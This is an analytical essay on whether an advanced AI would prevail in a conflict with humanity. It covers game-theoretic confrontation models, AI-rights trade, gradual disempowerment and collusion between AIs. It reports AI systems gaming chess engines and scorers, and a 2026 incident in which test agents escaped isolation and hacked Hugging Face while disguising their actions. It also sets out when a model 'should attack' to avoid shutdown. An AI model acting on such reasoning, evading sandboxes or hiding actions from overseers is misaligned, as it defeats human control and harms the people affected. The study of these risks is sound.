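*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI deciding whether to confront people. The AI receives one unit of reward for every period it keeps running, and in each period people shut it down with probability p. It values a reward one period away at a fraction γ of a reward now, so a γ close to 1 means a patient AI. Confronting people takes one period and reduces its reward by C, but it always succeeds, and nobody can shut the AI down afterwards.

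The AI's total expected reward is

- γ/(1 − γ) − C if it confronts people at once
- 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)) if it never does

Saklakov defines the AI's confrontation incentive, Δ, as the value of confronting humans minus the value of cooperating with them. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, confronting is worth 99 − C periods of reward, where C is the penalty for attacking, and cooperating is worth 50.25. The AI should therefore attack if the penalty is less than 48.75 periods of reward. An impatient AI with γ = 0.5 wouldn't attack even if there were no penalty and its risk of shutdown were 50% per period.

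The model then adds a human authority that knows Δ and can either trust the AI or try to shut it down first. If Δ is zero or positive, peace is not an equilibrium. A trusted AI would lose nothing by attacking, so people have reason to try to shut it down first. If Δ is negative, peace can be an equilibrium, because neither side gains by breaking it. Saklakov adds that people must also be able to tell that Δ is negative, since otherwise they might attack an AI that had no incentive to attack them.

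Assuming that confrontation always succeeds takes for granted the victory that critics of the chess comparison doubt. Suppose instead that an attack succeeds with probability q and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. With γ = 0.99, a 1% shutdown risk and no other cost, the AI should attack only if q is above 51%. If the shutdown risk is 0.1%, cooperating is worth about 91, and q must be above 92%. An AI that is unlikely to be shut down therefore needs much better odds of success to justify an attack.

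In the model, the AI earns the same reward per period before and after a takeover, so it fights only to keep running. This leaves out another motive for attacking, since an AI that wanted people's land, energy or computers would have more to gain. The model also rules out the bargains that Fearon describes, because neither side can offer the other anything.

### Making peace worth more than fighting

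Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, include the prize in their model. Each side can attack or ignore the other, with payoffs chosen for illustration:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side holds back (5,000 against 3,000) or attacks (1,000 against 0). In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. An "attack" means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals. For humans, that includes retraining a misaligned AI or replacing it with a better version, as software companies routinely do.

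Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think threats of legal punishment wouldn't deter a misaligned AI, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A contract not to fight wouldn't help either, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. They propose giving AIs the rights to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing power, and a court could enforce that small deal. Billions of such trades would make peace more valuable, because an attack would end them.

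Let T be the value of future trade to each side, and assume that any attack destroys it. Peace is then worth 3,000 + T, which is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack when T is above 2,000. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, though, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 by doing nothing. In this simple version, trade can make peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side still has to believe that the other will choose it.

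The argument is about moderately powerful AIs, which could do great harm but would risk losing an all-out conflict. An AI that was almost certain to win with little loss to itself would need a different reason to hold back. Salib and Goldstein think people may be able to sell their work for longer than many expect, because even an AI better than us at everything might pay us to do some tasks so that it could spend its time on more valuable ones. But the AI would also have to prefer buying our work to taking our resources. The case for trade is therefore strongest when the winner of a fight is hard to predict.

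### Losing influence without a fight

Trade lets an AI acquire computing power one unit at a time, without violence. Salib and Goldstein count this as an advantage, but it might also be a way for humans to lose control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator relies on police who can refuse orders. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, companies and governments that insist on using humans will lose out to those that don't. Institutions will then have less reason to care what people want. The paper compares this with states that live off oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

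Humanity could lose to two different degrees. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today while AI systems make most of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get necessities, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

Remedies in one area can weaken people's position in another. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people don't go hungry, but they come to rely on a state that no longer needs them.

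None of this requires any AI to seek power. Each system might do what its owner asked while together they moved society away from what people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 study, likewise describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent or defining event. Without such an event, a forecaster would have to pick a measure and a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but nobody could say what percentage would mean humanity had lost.

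The drift isn't inevitable. Labour's share of US GDP has stayed stable through more than a century of automation, although Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may replace human thinking in general. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions whether AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost their influence. Mass unemployment might shrink the markets that pay for AI, or provoke governments into restricting it. But people who wanted to stop the drift would have no obvious moment to act.

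### Does only the AI need to know its goal?

Defenders of the chess comparison can reply that observers don't have to agree on what counts as winning. A capable AI would steer towards its own goal whatever anyone else called the result, just as Deep Blue would have played equally well if the spectators had misunderstood the rules.

That is true of the AI's behaviour, but the spectators would then have been poor forecasters. The friend driving to the airport is predictable because the passenger knows the destination. If we know only that an AI reaches its goals, we can't tell whether it will end up controlling the world or only a few servers.

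Defenders can avoid naming the AI's goal by pointing to a step that most goals share. Saklakov uses a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues to argue that, for almost any reward function, a misaligned AI does best to avoid shutdown. A forecaster could then expect resistance to shutdown without knowing the AI's goal. But the theorem concerns reward functions picked at random, and developers don't pick them that way. Also, in Saklakov's model, avoiding shutdown means fighting humanity, because confrontation is the only way to remove the risk. Outside the model, an AI might instead avoid shutdown by being useful, striking a deal or hiding a copy of itself.

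Also, some goals can never be completed. An AI that wants as much computing power as possible can always want more, so its success is a matter of degree. If it could have seized everything but settled for 85%, it isn't clear whether it won.

The reply is strongest in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, where the AI is steering towards something incompatible with human survival or control. If such an AI reaches its goal, humans have lost by definition. But it is still uncertain whether an AI would have such a goal, and whether it would see a fight as the best way to reach it. The reply also assumes one AI with one goal. With thousands of competing AI systems, humans could lose control without any of the systems reaching its goal.

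## Conflict without fixed rules

People can't agree on what would end a conflict with an AI, or list everything the two sides might do in it. In chess, the legal moves can always be listed. White has 20 possible first moves, so a spectator who can't predict which one a grandmaster will choose still knows it will be one of those 20.

A situation has an open action space when nobody can list the possible moves in advance. A householder can lock every door and window, for example, but a burglar might get a job as her cleaner or talk her into lending him a key.

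### Rich domains

Yudkowsky calls such settings rich domains. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, gives two tests for whether a setting is rich relative to our own intelligence. First, its possibilities must be too many and too irregular for us to find all the best strategies. Second, our knowledge of how it works must not let us rule out particular events easily or show that a goal is out of reach.

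Chess, taken purely as a set of rules, passes the first test but not the second. Nobody can search the whole game, yet anyone can prove that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one. From narrowest to richest, the entry ranks the rules of tic-tac-toe, chess and Go, then real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above Go, despite its simple rules, because a real game also involves a pencil, a table and an opponent who might take a bribe.

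Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess without playing good moves, such as annoying or drugging the opponent, bribing the referee, or switching pieces when nobody is looking. Stockfish only receives a position and returns a legal move, so it can't use these methods or cheat in other ways, such as by editing the stored position. Some defenders of the chess comparison therefore treat Stockfish's record as the least we should expect from a superhuman AI, which could also look for a way around the rules if it was losing.

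Stockfish is also safe from its opponent, because no chess move can damage the computer it runs on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalising good reasoning, deals with agents that are part of the world they act on and are made of parts that can be modified. An AI in a real conflict would be this kind of agent, so its opponent could target its servers and the people guarding them.

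### The advantage of searching further

On one reading, an open action space favours the smarter side, which can search further through options nobody has listed. The AI might also avoid a fight it would lose, for example by hiding its aims until it was stronger. Somebody playing a grandmaster at a hopeless handicap has no such choice. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* remarked that the player could flip the board over, but that this would probably count as a forfeit unless he could also coerce his opponent or the judges.

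Arbital adds that where we don't know all the rules, we can't easily set a low upper limit on how well an AI might do. This is a good reason for caution, but a confident forecast that the AI would win requires a lower limit on how well it would do. A forecaster who can't rule out an AI victory can't tell, just from not knowing the options, whether its probability is 20% or 99%.

Arbital's fairly modest claim about rich domains is that we should give almost every superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of having strategies we can't foresee. The exception is a system whose options are as limited as those of a program that only reports what can be proved in formal mathematics.

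An AI can't exploit every physical connection. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but according to Arbital, an AI probably couldn't use that pull. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that the physics of energy production is so constraining and so well understood that any energy technology a superintelligence built would probably be one humans had at least considered, such as fusion power or wireless transmission. Software and persuasion may hold more surprises, though nobody knows how many.

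A toy model illustrates the advantage of searching faster. In it, some unlisted option would decide the conflict, and whichever side finds it first wins. If the AI searches ten times as fast as people and neither side has a head start, the AI finds it first with probability 10/11, or about 91%. It would have to search 99 times as fast to reach 99%. If people also have a 30% chance of shutting the AI down before either side finds anything, the AI's chance falls from 91% to 0.7 × 91%, or about 64%. The model assumes that a decisive option exists, which a forecaster can't check in advance.

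### Leaving the game

The other reading is that the lack of fixed rules undermines the forecast, because humans don't have to follow rules either. They could cut the power to a data centre, refuse to do business with a company that an AI runs, or send in soldiers. A grandmaster who unplugged Stockfish to avoid losing would forfeit under the rules of chess, but no such rule would apply in a conflict with AI.

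None of these options takes much intelligence to find, but that also means an AI could list them as easily as we can and prepare for them. Cutting the power works only if people know which machines the AI is running on, and refusing to deal with it works only if enough people refuse.

In *A metaphor* (2000), Blay Whitby made an early version of the objection, calling the chess analogy for a robot takeover simple and wrong. Chess needs a closed world, prescribed moves and players with a motive to play, and the real world differs on all three. He argues that the less the world resembles the formal structure of chess, the less likely a takeover becomes.

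If the world is unlike chess, results from chess are weaker evidence that an AI would win, but they aren't evidence that it would lose. An attacker can succeed in a contest unlike chess, as burglars do when they break into houses.

A rating earned under fixed rules has the same problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the skills an AI has shown in tests will decide a conflict, in which case it wins 99% of the time. Otherwise, something nobody has tested will decide it, and a forecaster with no evidence about that case gives the AI a 50% chance. Her overall forecast is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 50%, or about 75%. To reach 95%, she would need to be 91% sure that the AI would also win in the untested case, and the rating can't justify that confidence.

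Whitby's advice follows from the three differences. People shouldn't connect an AI to the world without good reason, let the result depend on one type of intelligence, or give the AI a need or desire to start playing. AI companies try to follow the first part when they test systems in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet and the company's other machines, but several sandboxes failed in 2026.

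### Cheating at chess

Language models play much worse chess than Stockfish, but unlike Stockfish, they can cheat. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had language models play against a stronger opponent. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, tampered with the game's software without being prompted to. OpenAI's o3 did this in 88% of runs. Chat models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only when the researchers nudged them.

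A forecaster who knew only the two players' chess ratings could not have predicted this. But the models' behaviour also doesn't show that they were strong. They faced an opponent they couldn't beat, and *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents given impossible tasks, points out that persistent agents doing ordinary work can start looking for loopholes once legitimate methods fail.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, consider a single chess environment too narrow and artificial to support general conclusions. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a sales agent that can't meet its quota honestly can record an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant can hide a message recommending that its user switch to a different assistant. Every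 model they tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so the most and the two Claude models the least.

They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In every pair, the later model exploited the settings more often, with increases of 32% to 170%. Telling models not to exploit particular flaws reduced the behaviour but didn't stop it.

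These figures measure how often a system goes outside the rules, not how well it does so. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues included exploits that take little skill so they could compare weak models with strong ones. The rates also depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* cites METR's finding that models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks.

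*CheatBench* (2026), a newer test, gives models a fairer chance to win honestly. It sets agents 30 chess puzzles and 20 Go positions against Stockfish or KataGo, with an hour and six restarts for each. It presents the engine as another model's agent and the games as a tournament of playing ability. The agent starts from a favourable position, so cheating is harder to excuse than it would be if defeat were certain.

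### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known flaw and asked it to use the flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had also isolated the agents from the internet and, it believed, from one another.

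About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its systems. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions over five days and said the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed linked to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

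Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what had happened, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, the agents developed a cheat within four hours that worked on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days on ways to get it past the automated scorer.

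In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) explains that the agents expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers, and that most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for reference solutions. In both accounts, the agents wanted a better test result, not power for its own sake.

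Cotra found organised projects that outlasted the agents working on them, and agents that risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something. She had expected a few separate escapes. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised as something else. The examples she saw looked like small trials and were fairly obvious, but she couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

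People judged the attack differently. OpenAI called the models' actions unintended and a byproduct of trying to solve the test, though it also described the breach as a "warning shot". Cotra thought that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within another six months, which could grow as the company gave it more work.

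One reader asked whether "rogue" was the right word for systems that might simply have been trying hard to finish the task. Another wondered why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no outside connection.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK cautions that losing control 80 times does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

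### How much strategy did it take?

The July attack is good evidence that an action space can be open even where skilled people have tried to close it. The agents reached something outside the limits that OpenAI's staff had set. Even an accurate score on ExploitGym would have measured only how well they performed inside the test.

The attack is weaker evidence of how the agents would do against a determined opponent. OpenAI admitted afterwards that it hadn't monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR. Hugging Face wasn't expecting an attack from a test at another company. The agents may be very skilled, but breaking in under these conditions doesn't prove it.

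The test also gave no extra penalty for cheating. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating, according to an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Fortune report, describes the analysis.

If a pass scores 1 and any failure scores 0, an agent that can't solve the task should cheat even if cheating works only once in a hundred tries. If getting caught scored −1, cheating would have to work more than half the time to be worthwhile. An AI planning to act against humanity would be closer to the second case, since people who discovered a failed attempt would probably shut the AI down. Knox thinks the lack of a penalty for getting caught was probably one cause of the cheating, which suggests that some of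 it might disappear under different scoring.

Surprising behaviour doesn't prove superior ability. Yudkowsky points out that a system less competent than people overall can still be unpredictable because it searches possibilities they handle badly. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm (a program that keeps random changes when they help) that built a clock circuit by wiring transistors into a radio, even though it had no strategy. The beginner-level program that beat KataGo is a similar case.

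The agents at OpenAI were more impressive than that, because they divided up work and planned over several days. But there is no agreed scale for scoring what they did. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) finds that even researchers who study chess measure different things as strategic reasoning. Some study intuition or attitudes to risk, others playing strength, and others how closely a program's moves resemble a human's.

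Two gaps in the evidence suggest that the danger may be greater than known incidents show. The public learns only about detected incidents, so the count would miss a system that concealed its actions well. Cotra also notes that the agents in July were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they easily could have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause.

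A later incident tested how quickly people can stop an AI. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI owned the machines, had been on alert for two months and only had to stop one run. Stopping an AI that had spread to other people's computers would probably take much longer.

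## Humanity as a divided opponent

A chess player has one aim, knows that a game is under way, and controls all her pieces, which cannot change sides. Humanity has no such player, so states, companies and individuals would each decide what to do about a dangerous AI, and many of them compete with one another. Some might not notice a conflict at all, because a blackout or a bank failure can look like an accident or the work of a rival country. Others might side with the AI for money, out of fear, or because they think it is a tool that serves them.

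Because humanity is divided, an AI might need much less strength than it would take to beat everyone at once. The best-known evidence comes from the sixteenth century.

### Small forces with local allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares three conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. Two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several of his battles the enemy had more cannon.

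Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He guesses that the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had dealt with unfamiliar peoples before and the locals had not. He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with only a modest advantage, and that an AI might do the same.

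In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes a takeover as a diplomatic process. The conqueror gets people to obey by convincing them that others will accept its claim to power. It defeats rivals one at a time and gains allies with each victory.

A toy model shows how division can let a weaker force win. A force of strength 12 faces ten kingdoms of strength 10, and each kingdom it defeats adds 5 to its strength. It would lose to all ten together. If it fights them one by one, its strength after six victories is 42, more than the combined 40 of the four remaining kingdoms. The last five kingdoms could have stopped it by uniting after the fifth defeat, when they had 50 against its 37, but only if they had foreseen the danger.

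Many historians doubt that a small force won in Mexico. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* rejects the idea that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes the war as in many respects a civil war among native peoples.

Navarrete (2021), in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan*, finds it impossible to believe that Cortés really commanded rulers who were far richer than he was and whose food kept him alive. Cortés learned everything he knew about local politics from his allies, through his interpreter, Malintzin. After the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, he wanted to attack it head-on, but his allies suggested or imposed long campaigns against the cities that paid it tribute. These campaigns gave the allies more power and prevented Cortés from taking over the tribute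 network.

The city-state of Tlaxcala was Cortés's most important ally. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of a later Restall book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Tlaxcala's leaders chose the Spaniards' route to the Aztec capital and planned the massacre of the lords of Cholula, who had recently switched allegiance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs.

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease explains more of the conquistadors' success than cunning does. Smallpox killed much of the population of Mexico and Peru, and Europeans couldn't conquer African states until the late nineteenth century, even though some had no better technology than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but withdrew that caveat after reading three history books. Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who is another of the essay's examples, was not helped by plague or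 civil war.

On the historians' account, the conquest of Mexico is better evidence that people will join a dangerous newcomer to defeat a neighbour than that a clever few can beat a great many. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spain's allies didn't expect it to rule them directly, because empires in the region taxed the cities they defeated but didn't try to run their politics or religion. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but Spain eventually broke its treaties and dominated the whole region.

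Kokotajlo imagines something similar with AI. One group of people with AI advisers defeats another group, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. The winners would have assumed that the AI would remain a tool, as earlier technologies had.

But none of this made the winner predictable. Navarrete thinks the allies expected the Aztec leadership to negotiate a surrender, as the losers of earlier wars had. Instead, the new Aztec leader, Cuauhtémoc, killed his rivals and refused to settle, and no one, including Cortés, could control the war any longer. Asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same. The conquests show that a weaker party can take over, but they don't support odds of 99%.

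A united opponent has weaknesses too. Pizarro could give orders to much of the Inca Empire because he held its ruler, Atahualpa, captive. An AI could not control humanity this way, because no one person rules all of it.

### When everyone must hold, and when one is enough

Whether division helps or hurts depends on the kind of defence. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes two kinds. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the least careful member provides. If each farmer on a low-lying island maintains one stretch of the dike, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under the best-shot rule, the best single effort protects everyone, as when one laboratory finds a cure.

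Suppose 20 defenders each independently do their job 95% of the time. If all of them must succeed, the defense holds with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. If any one of them can stop the threat, the defense holds about 64% of the time even when each has only a 5% chance of success, because the chance that all 20 fail is again 0.95^20. The number of defenders who must succeed can therefore matter more than how reliable each one is.

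The difference grows with the number of defenders. With 100 of them, the chance that all hold falls to 0.6%, and the chance that at least one stops the threat rises to 99.4%.

Real defences against an AI include both kinds:

| Defence | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a dangerous model from being stolen | Weakest link | One theft is enough |
| Agreeing not to build a dangerous system | Weakest link | One developer can break the agreement |
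| Securing computers that an AI could hide on | Mostly weakest link | It needs only some insecure machines |
| Refusing to do business with an AI | In between | Each refusal costs it something |
| Noticing that an AI is working against people | Best shot | One alert person can raise the alarm |
| Finding a patch, a vaccine or a trick that beats the AI | Best shot | Others can copy the first success |

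In a weak-link example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), one company's strong security offers limited protection if its competitors release vulnerable systems that criminals can exploit. Many cases are less extreme. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) call softened versions of the two rules "weaker-link" and "better-shot", and their examples include dikes, atmospheric monitoring and computer viruses.

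Some defences also need one party to succeed first and then many others. One laboratory can design a vaccine, but many countries have to make and distribute it. Similarly, governments have to believe the engineer who spots a hostile AI. If at least one of the 20 must find an answer and all 20 must then apply it, their chance of success is 64% × 36%, or about 23%.

These figures assume that the defenders succeed or fail independently. If all 20 use the same software and always succeed or fail together, the chance that everyone holds rises from 36% to 95%, so uniform defences help when one weak spot is fatal. But the chance that at least one stops the threat falls from 64% to 5%, so varied defences are better when one success is enough.

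AI companies rely on variety in their safety methods, hoping that one will catch what another misses, a strategy called defence in depth. Three methods that each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour would together miss 0.1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines how far such methods fail in the same ways. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that AI monitors have the same blind spots if they all run on one underlying model.

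### Leaving it to someone else

The defenders also have to contribute to their common defence. Hirshleifer found that people neglect it more when it depends on the best shot than when it depends on the weakest link.

Two farmers share an island that is worth 3 to each of them if it stays dry. Suppose each must maintain a stretch of dike at a cost of 1. If one farmer does his part, the other gets 3 − 1 = 2 by doing hers and nothing by leaving a gap, so she does it. Now suppose a single pump, also costing 1, would keep the whole island dry. If he has already bought one, she gets 3 by doing nothing and 2 by buying another. Each would rather the other paid for the pump, so neither may buy one.

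*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this prediction in experiments. The 64% chance that at least one of the 20 defenders succeeds may therefore be too optimistic. If 15 of them leave the work to others, the chance falls to 23%.

The weakest-link result is more encouraging, and Hirshleifer thinks it helps explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. But while a farmer next to a dike knows that the sea is coming, people might not recognise an AI conflict as a disaster until late. Unlike the farmer, some weak links would also profit from being weak. A company that releases a dangerous model, for example, keeps the revenue and shares the harm with everyone else.

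The farmers also have to trust each other. If one farmer expects her neighbour to leave a gap, maintaining her own stretch costs her 1 and gains her nothing. Of two groups of identical farmers, one could therefore end up with a perfect dike and the other with none, depending on what they expected. Meetings, inspections and treaties can help because they give each side a reason to expect the other to do its part.

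### Rival governments

States are in a similar position, and they also fear one another. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) explain that companies and countries tend to spend too little on safety because they pay for their own measures but share the benefits with everyone. A great power might still find it worthwhile to pay for some measures alone, such as setting and enforcing standards that suit it. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that acting alone can also speed up a race.

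The United States and China are the most important case. Rendall and colleagues report that many Americans now describe the two as being in a race, and quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In their view, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but American efforts could change that. Strategists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to feel safer make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind.

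AI makes the dilemma worse because its strength is hard to measure. Satellites can photograph missiles, but neither side can be sure how capable the other's AI systems are, and a secret cyberattack might already have weakened one side without its knowledge. Rendall and colleagues think both sides could enter a war, each believing it would probably win. They add that third parties could use AI for deception on a large scale. A hostile AI might be one of those third parties, and it would gain if each government blamed the other for the AI's attacks.

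Domestic politics can also undo a joint defence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of US President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. President Trump revoked it after taking office in 2025. A treaty to stop dangerous AI development would have to survive many such changes of government in every country that mattered.

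Rivalry has some advantages for best-shot defences, which depend on the strongest single effort. A rival state has its own intelligence agencies, its own AI models and a strong incentive to look for problems in the other's laboratories. If an AI had quietly taken over part of one government, the other might be the first to notice. But the compromised government might dismiss its rival's warning as a trick.

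### Is the AI one player?

The AI side may be divided too. Developers run many copies of each model, and several companies have models of similar strength.

Copies of one model start with the same weights, so they might share the same goals. Wu's student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) assumes that the parts of an AI system would always have identical interests and never betray one another. But if each copy only wants to finish its own task, copies with competing tasks have different interests. In the Hugging Face attack, about 500 of OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents took no part. It isn't clear whether they refused or were busy with something else.

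Different AIs have reason to oppose one another. Wu argues that if one AI tried to exterminate humanity, others might interfere because they wouldn't want a competitor to grow stronger. They would need only enough power to block it, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate everyone. The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, seven years after scientists discovered nuclear fission, so even a decisive discovery can leave rivals years to respond.

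*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a gentler form of competition. Each AI can take what it likes from the people in its own area, but they can move to a rival's area if the rival takes less. Suppose an AI can take 100 this year, after which most people leave and it gets 10 a year. Or it can take 40 every year, and they stay. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, taking less is better when

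40/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 10δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least two-thirds. A patient AI would therefore restrain itself. But people can't take farmland or power stations with them, and if the rivals agree to take equally, there is no point in moving.

Rival AIs might well agree to cooperate at people's expense. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that this is rational for two AIs if it makes their goals easier to reach. They may not even need to discuss it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites growing evidence that simple pricing programs sometimes learn to keep prices high together, although nobody designed them to.

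*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that collusion is easier when a few parties meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. Arithmetic shows why the number matters. Suppose n sellers keep prices high and share a profit of 100 a month. A seller who undercuts the rest gets the whole 100 once, and then a price war leaves everybody with nothing. Keeping to the agreement pays if

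(100/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ is the value of next month's profit relative to this month's. Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5, ten need 0.9 and a hundred need 0.99.

Three or four leading AIs would be able to divide up the world more easily than hundreds would. The number might not matter if the AIs were copies of one model, because each could expect the others to choose as it does.

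People can try to break up such alliances. Competition authorities often don't punish the first cartel member to confess, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* looks at how methods from human law and markets might be adapted to AI. An AI might earn a reward for reporting another. But the reward would be worth little to a misaligned AI that expected its owner to retrain it anyway.

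### People advised by the second-best AI

The contest looks quite different if some AIs are on humanity's side. In Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee points out that a person can get an even chance against a chess engine by running a copy of it and playing its moves. He thinks the question is whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI.

The Elo formula supports him in the case of chess. An amateur who copied the moves of an engine rated 100 points below her opponent's would have an expected score of 36%, however badly she played on her own.

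Barak and Edelman make a similar argument with two imaginary firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. They doubt the second would have a large advantage, because they expect extra intelligence to help little with long-range strategy. They also expect that developers could extract useful short-term tools even from a system that makes long-term plans. They wrote in 2022, when reinforcement learning had had little success outside games. Developers have since used it to train reasoning models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face planned over several days, so an adviser built for short tasks might not stay limited to them.

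Advisers also have to be trustworthy. In chess, nobody needs to understand an engine's moves, because thousands of past games show that they work. A conflict would have no such record. Barak and Edelman say their adviser would have to explain how each decision improved something measurable, such as revenue or market share, but accept that the only explanation of a brilliant chess move may be a huge tree of possible continuations. People would have to choose between advice they could check and stronger advice they had to follow blindly, and their opponent would not face that choice.

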